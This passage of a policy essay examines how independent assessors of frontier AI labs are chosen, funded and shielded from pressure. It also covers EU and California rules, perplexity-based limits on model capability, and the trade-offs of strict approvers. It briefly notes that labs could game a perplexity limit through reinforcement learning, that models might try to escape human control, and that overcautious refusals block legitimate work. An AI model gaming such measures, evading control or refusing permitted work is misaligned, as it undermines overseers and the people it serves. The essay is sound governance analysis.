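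An assessor would look for performance pressure in internal messages and conversations with employees. The leaked Meta documents were informative because employees had written down why they were sparing an advertiser. An assessor who sees test results but no messages might learn that a model is dangerous but not that a manager had asked someone to hurry the tests. An OpenAI employee who has just seen three safety colleagues dismissed may not want the company to know about a conversation with an assessor.

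OpenAI answers that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also says assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and its choice of assessors but argues that it doesn't fulfil Altman's promise. That seems fair. Korbak and colleagues had asked OpenAI in their letter to keep that promise.

### Who can dismiss the assessor?

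Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has there. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts people from AI labs. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to give up the audit.

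METR's report on Anthropic is some evidence against such a complete dismissal, since its findings led to calls for regulation. But Anthropic had invited the assessment and wanted to look open. The harder test will come when an assessor wants to publish something that could delay an important launch.

In Gujarat, auditors became more honest when researchers assigned them at random, paid them from a central fund and checked their work. Labs still choose their own assessors. OpenAI also approves each person Transluce sends, though it can screen only for things like security and conflicts of interest. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, which removes one reason to please the company but not the wish to be invited back. The two have already agreed that they intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027.

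Public funding could help assessors resist pressure from labs. If a public body chose and paid them, a lab could no longer replace a critical assessor with a friendlier one, but someone would have to keep the labs from lobbying that body. Anthropic has set a target date of 15 December 2026 for a proposal on how governments might support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

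Scheduling assessments independently of releases can also protect assessors from pressure. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the strongest internal models of several companies at once, and METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically rather than before each release. Assessors with no launch date to meet avoid the rush that seems to have harmed drug reviews, and can also examine models that a company never sells. However, a company may start selling a model between assessments.

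Even an independent assessor needs someone to act on its findings. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research warns that the assessments may achieve little if they have little influence on decisions. Transluce will give its full report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, that committee can require stronger safeguards or halt a release.

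It is unclear how freely the committee would use that power. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign page, points out that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. Those nine have a duty both to the nonprofit's mission and to a business with investors. The Future of Life Institute recommends the more direct step of stopping OpenAI's leaders from overriding the Safety Advisory Group.

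### What the law requires

The assessors are inside the labs because the labs invited them. Anthropic also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators, but a pledge is easier to abandon than a legal duty. Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals at OpenAI show the danger of this approach.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes somewhat further. It is voluntary, but signing it gives a company an accepted way to show that it follows the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. Signatories must have qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless a model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already gone through the process, or the company searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't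 find one. The second exception could become important, because few organisations can do this work.

The code also addresses pressure on approvers in its examples of a healthy risk culture. One is giving the staff who assess risks enough independence, and the right incentives, to judge without bias. Another is an anonymous survey showing that staff feel able to raise concerns. If labs ran such a survey every year and published the results, outsiders could see whether more approvers felt pressure than before, which nobody can see now. But these are examples, not firm requirements, so a lab could pay its reviewers partly in shares and still say it follows the code.

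California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers have to publish a safety framework and say how much they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. The law helps whistleblowers more directly. If an employee who works on serious safety risks reports a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to deal with it, the company may not punish them for doing so. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns and send monthly updates to the person who raised the concern.

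This protection makes it safer to report a danger, but it covers little of approvers' ordinary work. The danger has to involve a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A security engineer who gets a poor performance review after refusing to open a connection for a coding agent could hardly use it. The law also doesn't include outside evaluators among the people an employee can report to, so it might not help someone whose employer dismissed them for telling METR too much.

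### Limits that bind rivals too

Assessors and whistleblower laws do not help much when the chief executive's argument for a launch is that a competitor has already released something similar. That argument no longer works if the competitor has to wait too.

Some lab leaders seem to want AI development to slow down. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, believes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at top speed for much longer. But the Future of Life Institute found that the labs' mid-2026 calls for a pause all came with heavy conditions. Companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time, on terms that others could verify. No lab offered to pause first, or explained what would start a pause, what would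 end it and who would decide.

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more definite proposal, which The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Labs would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits would change over time.

Following Pachocki, they suggest using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A lower score means better predictions. If a model gives the word that comes next a one-in-four chance each time, its perplexity is 4. Chances that alternate between one in two and one in eight also give 4, because the calculation uses a geometric average. Perplexity is easy to measure and leaves little room for opinion, so a deployer would find it hard to talk an approver into a different number.

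Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work together, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that labs could easily game it, and that relying on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is serious because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A model could then become more dangerous while staying within a limit on perplexity, much as workers in Holmstrom and Milgrom's account neglect whatever their employer doesn't measure.

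Whichever measure the labs choose, somebody has to judge whether the safeguards at each limit are adequate. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that anyone can yet do this reliably. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standard safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute. Without such standards, assessors have to rely on their own judgement, which pressure can distort. Cotra therefore wants labs to publish more of their evidence so that many people can argue about what it means. Anthropic, by contrast, removed much of this evidence from METR's report.

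A common rule is also not enough if each lab enforces it on itself. All the emissions stations in New York applied the same state standard, yet they passed more dirty cars when a rival station was nearby. Unless someone else checks, labs under a shared limit would compete on how generously they interpret it instead of how fast they release models.

### The cost of a firm approver

These remedies all make it easier to refuse, and a company can take them too far. When Anthropic's safeguards kept professional biologists from using Fable for their work, the people who might have benefited from their research also lost something, although nobody could identify those people. Approvers sometimes learn of such losses only through pressure from deployers.

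A stricter approver can let more harm through, because people find ways around it. Suppose a company's agents make 1,000 requests, of which 20 are harmful. A lenient approver misses 5 of the harmful requests and a strict one misses only 1, but the strict one also refuses many more harmless requests. If 10% of users are annoyed enough to turn all checks off, and their requests are as risky as everyone else's, about 3 harmful requests get through, which is still fewer than 5. If more than about 21% turn the checks off, the lenient approver becomes the better choice, assuming that nobody turns the checks off under it.

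OpenAI prevents this among its own engineers by not letting them choose full access. But a rule that nobody can switch off makes every wrong refusal more harmful, so the company needs a quick way to appeal. A second reviewer who never hears from the first, and who sees the evidence but not the complaint, could decide appeals on their merits. The company could also send that reviewer a sample of approvals that nobody has appealed. Otherwise the second reviewer would only correct refusals, and every correction would expand what is permitted.
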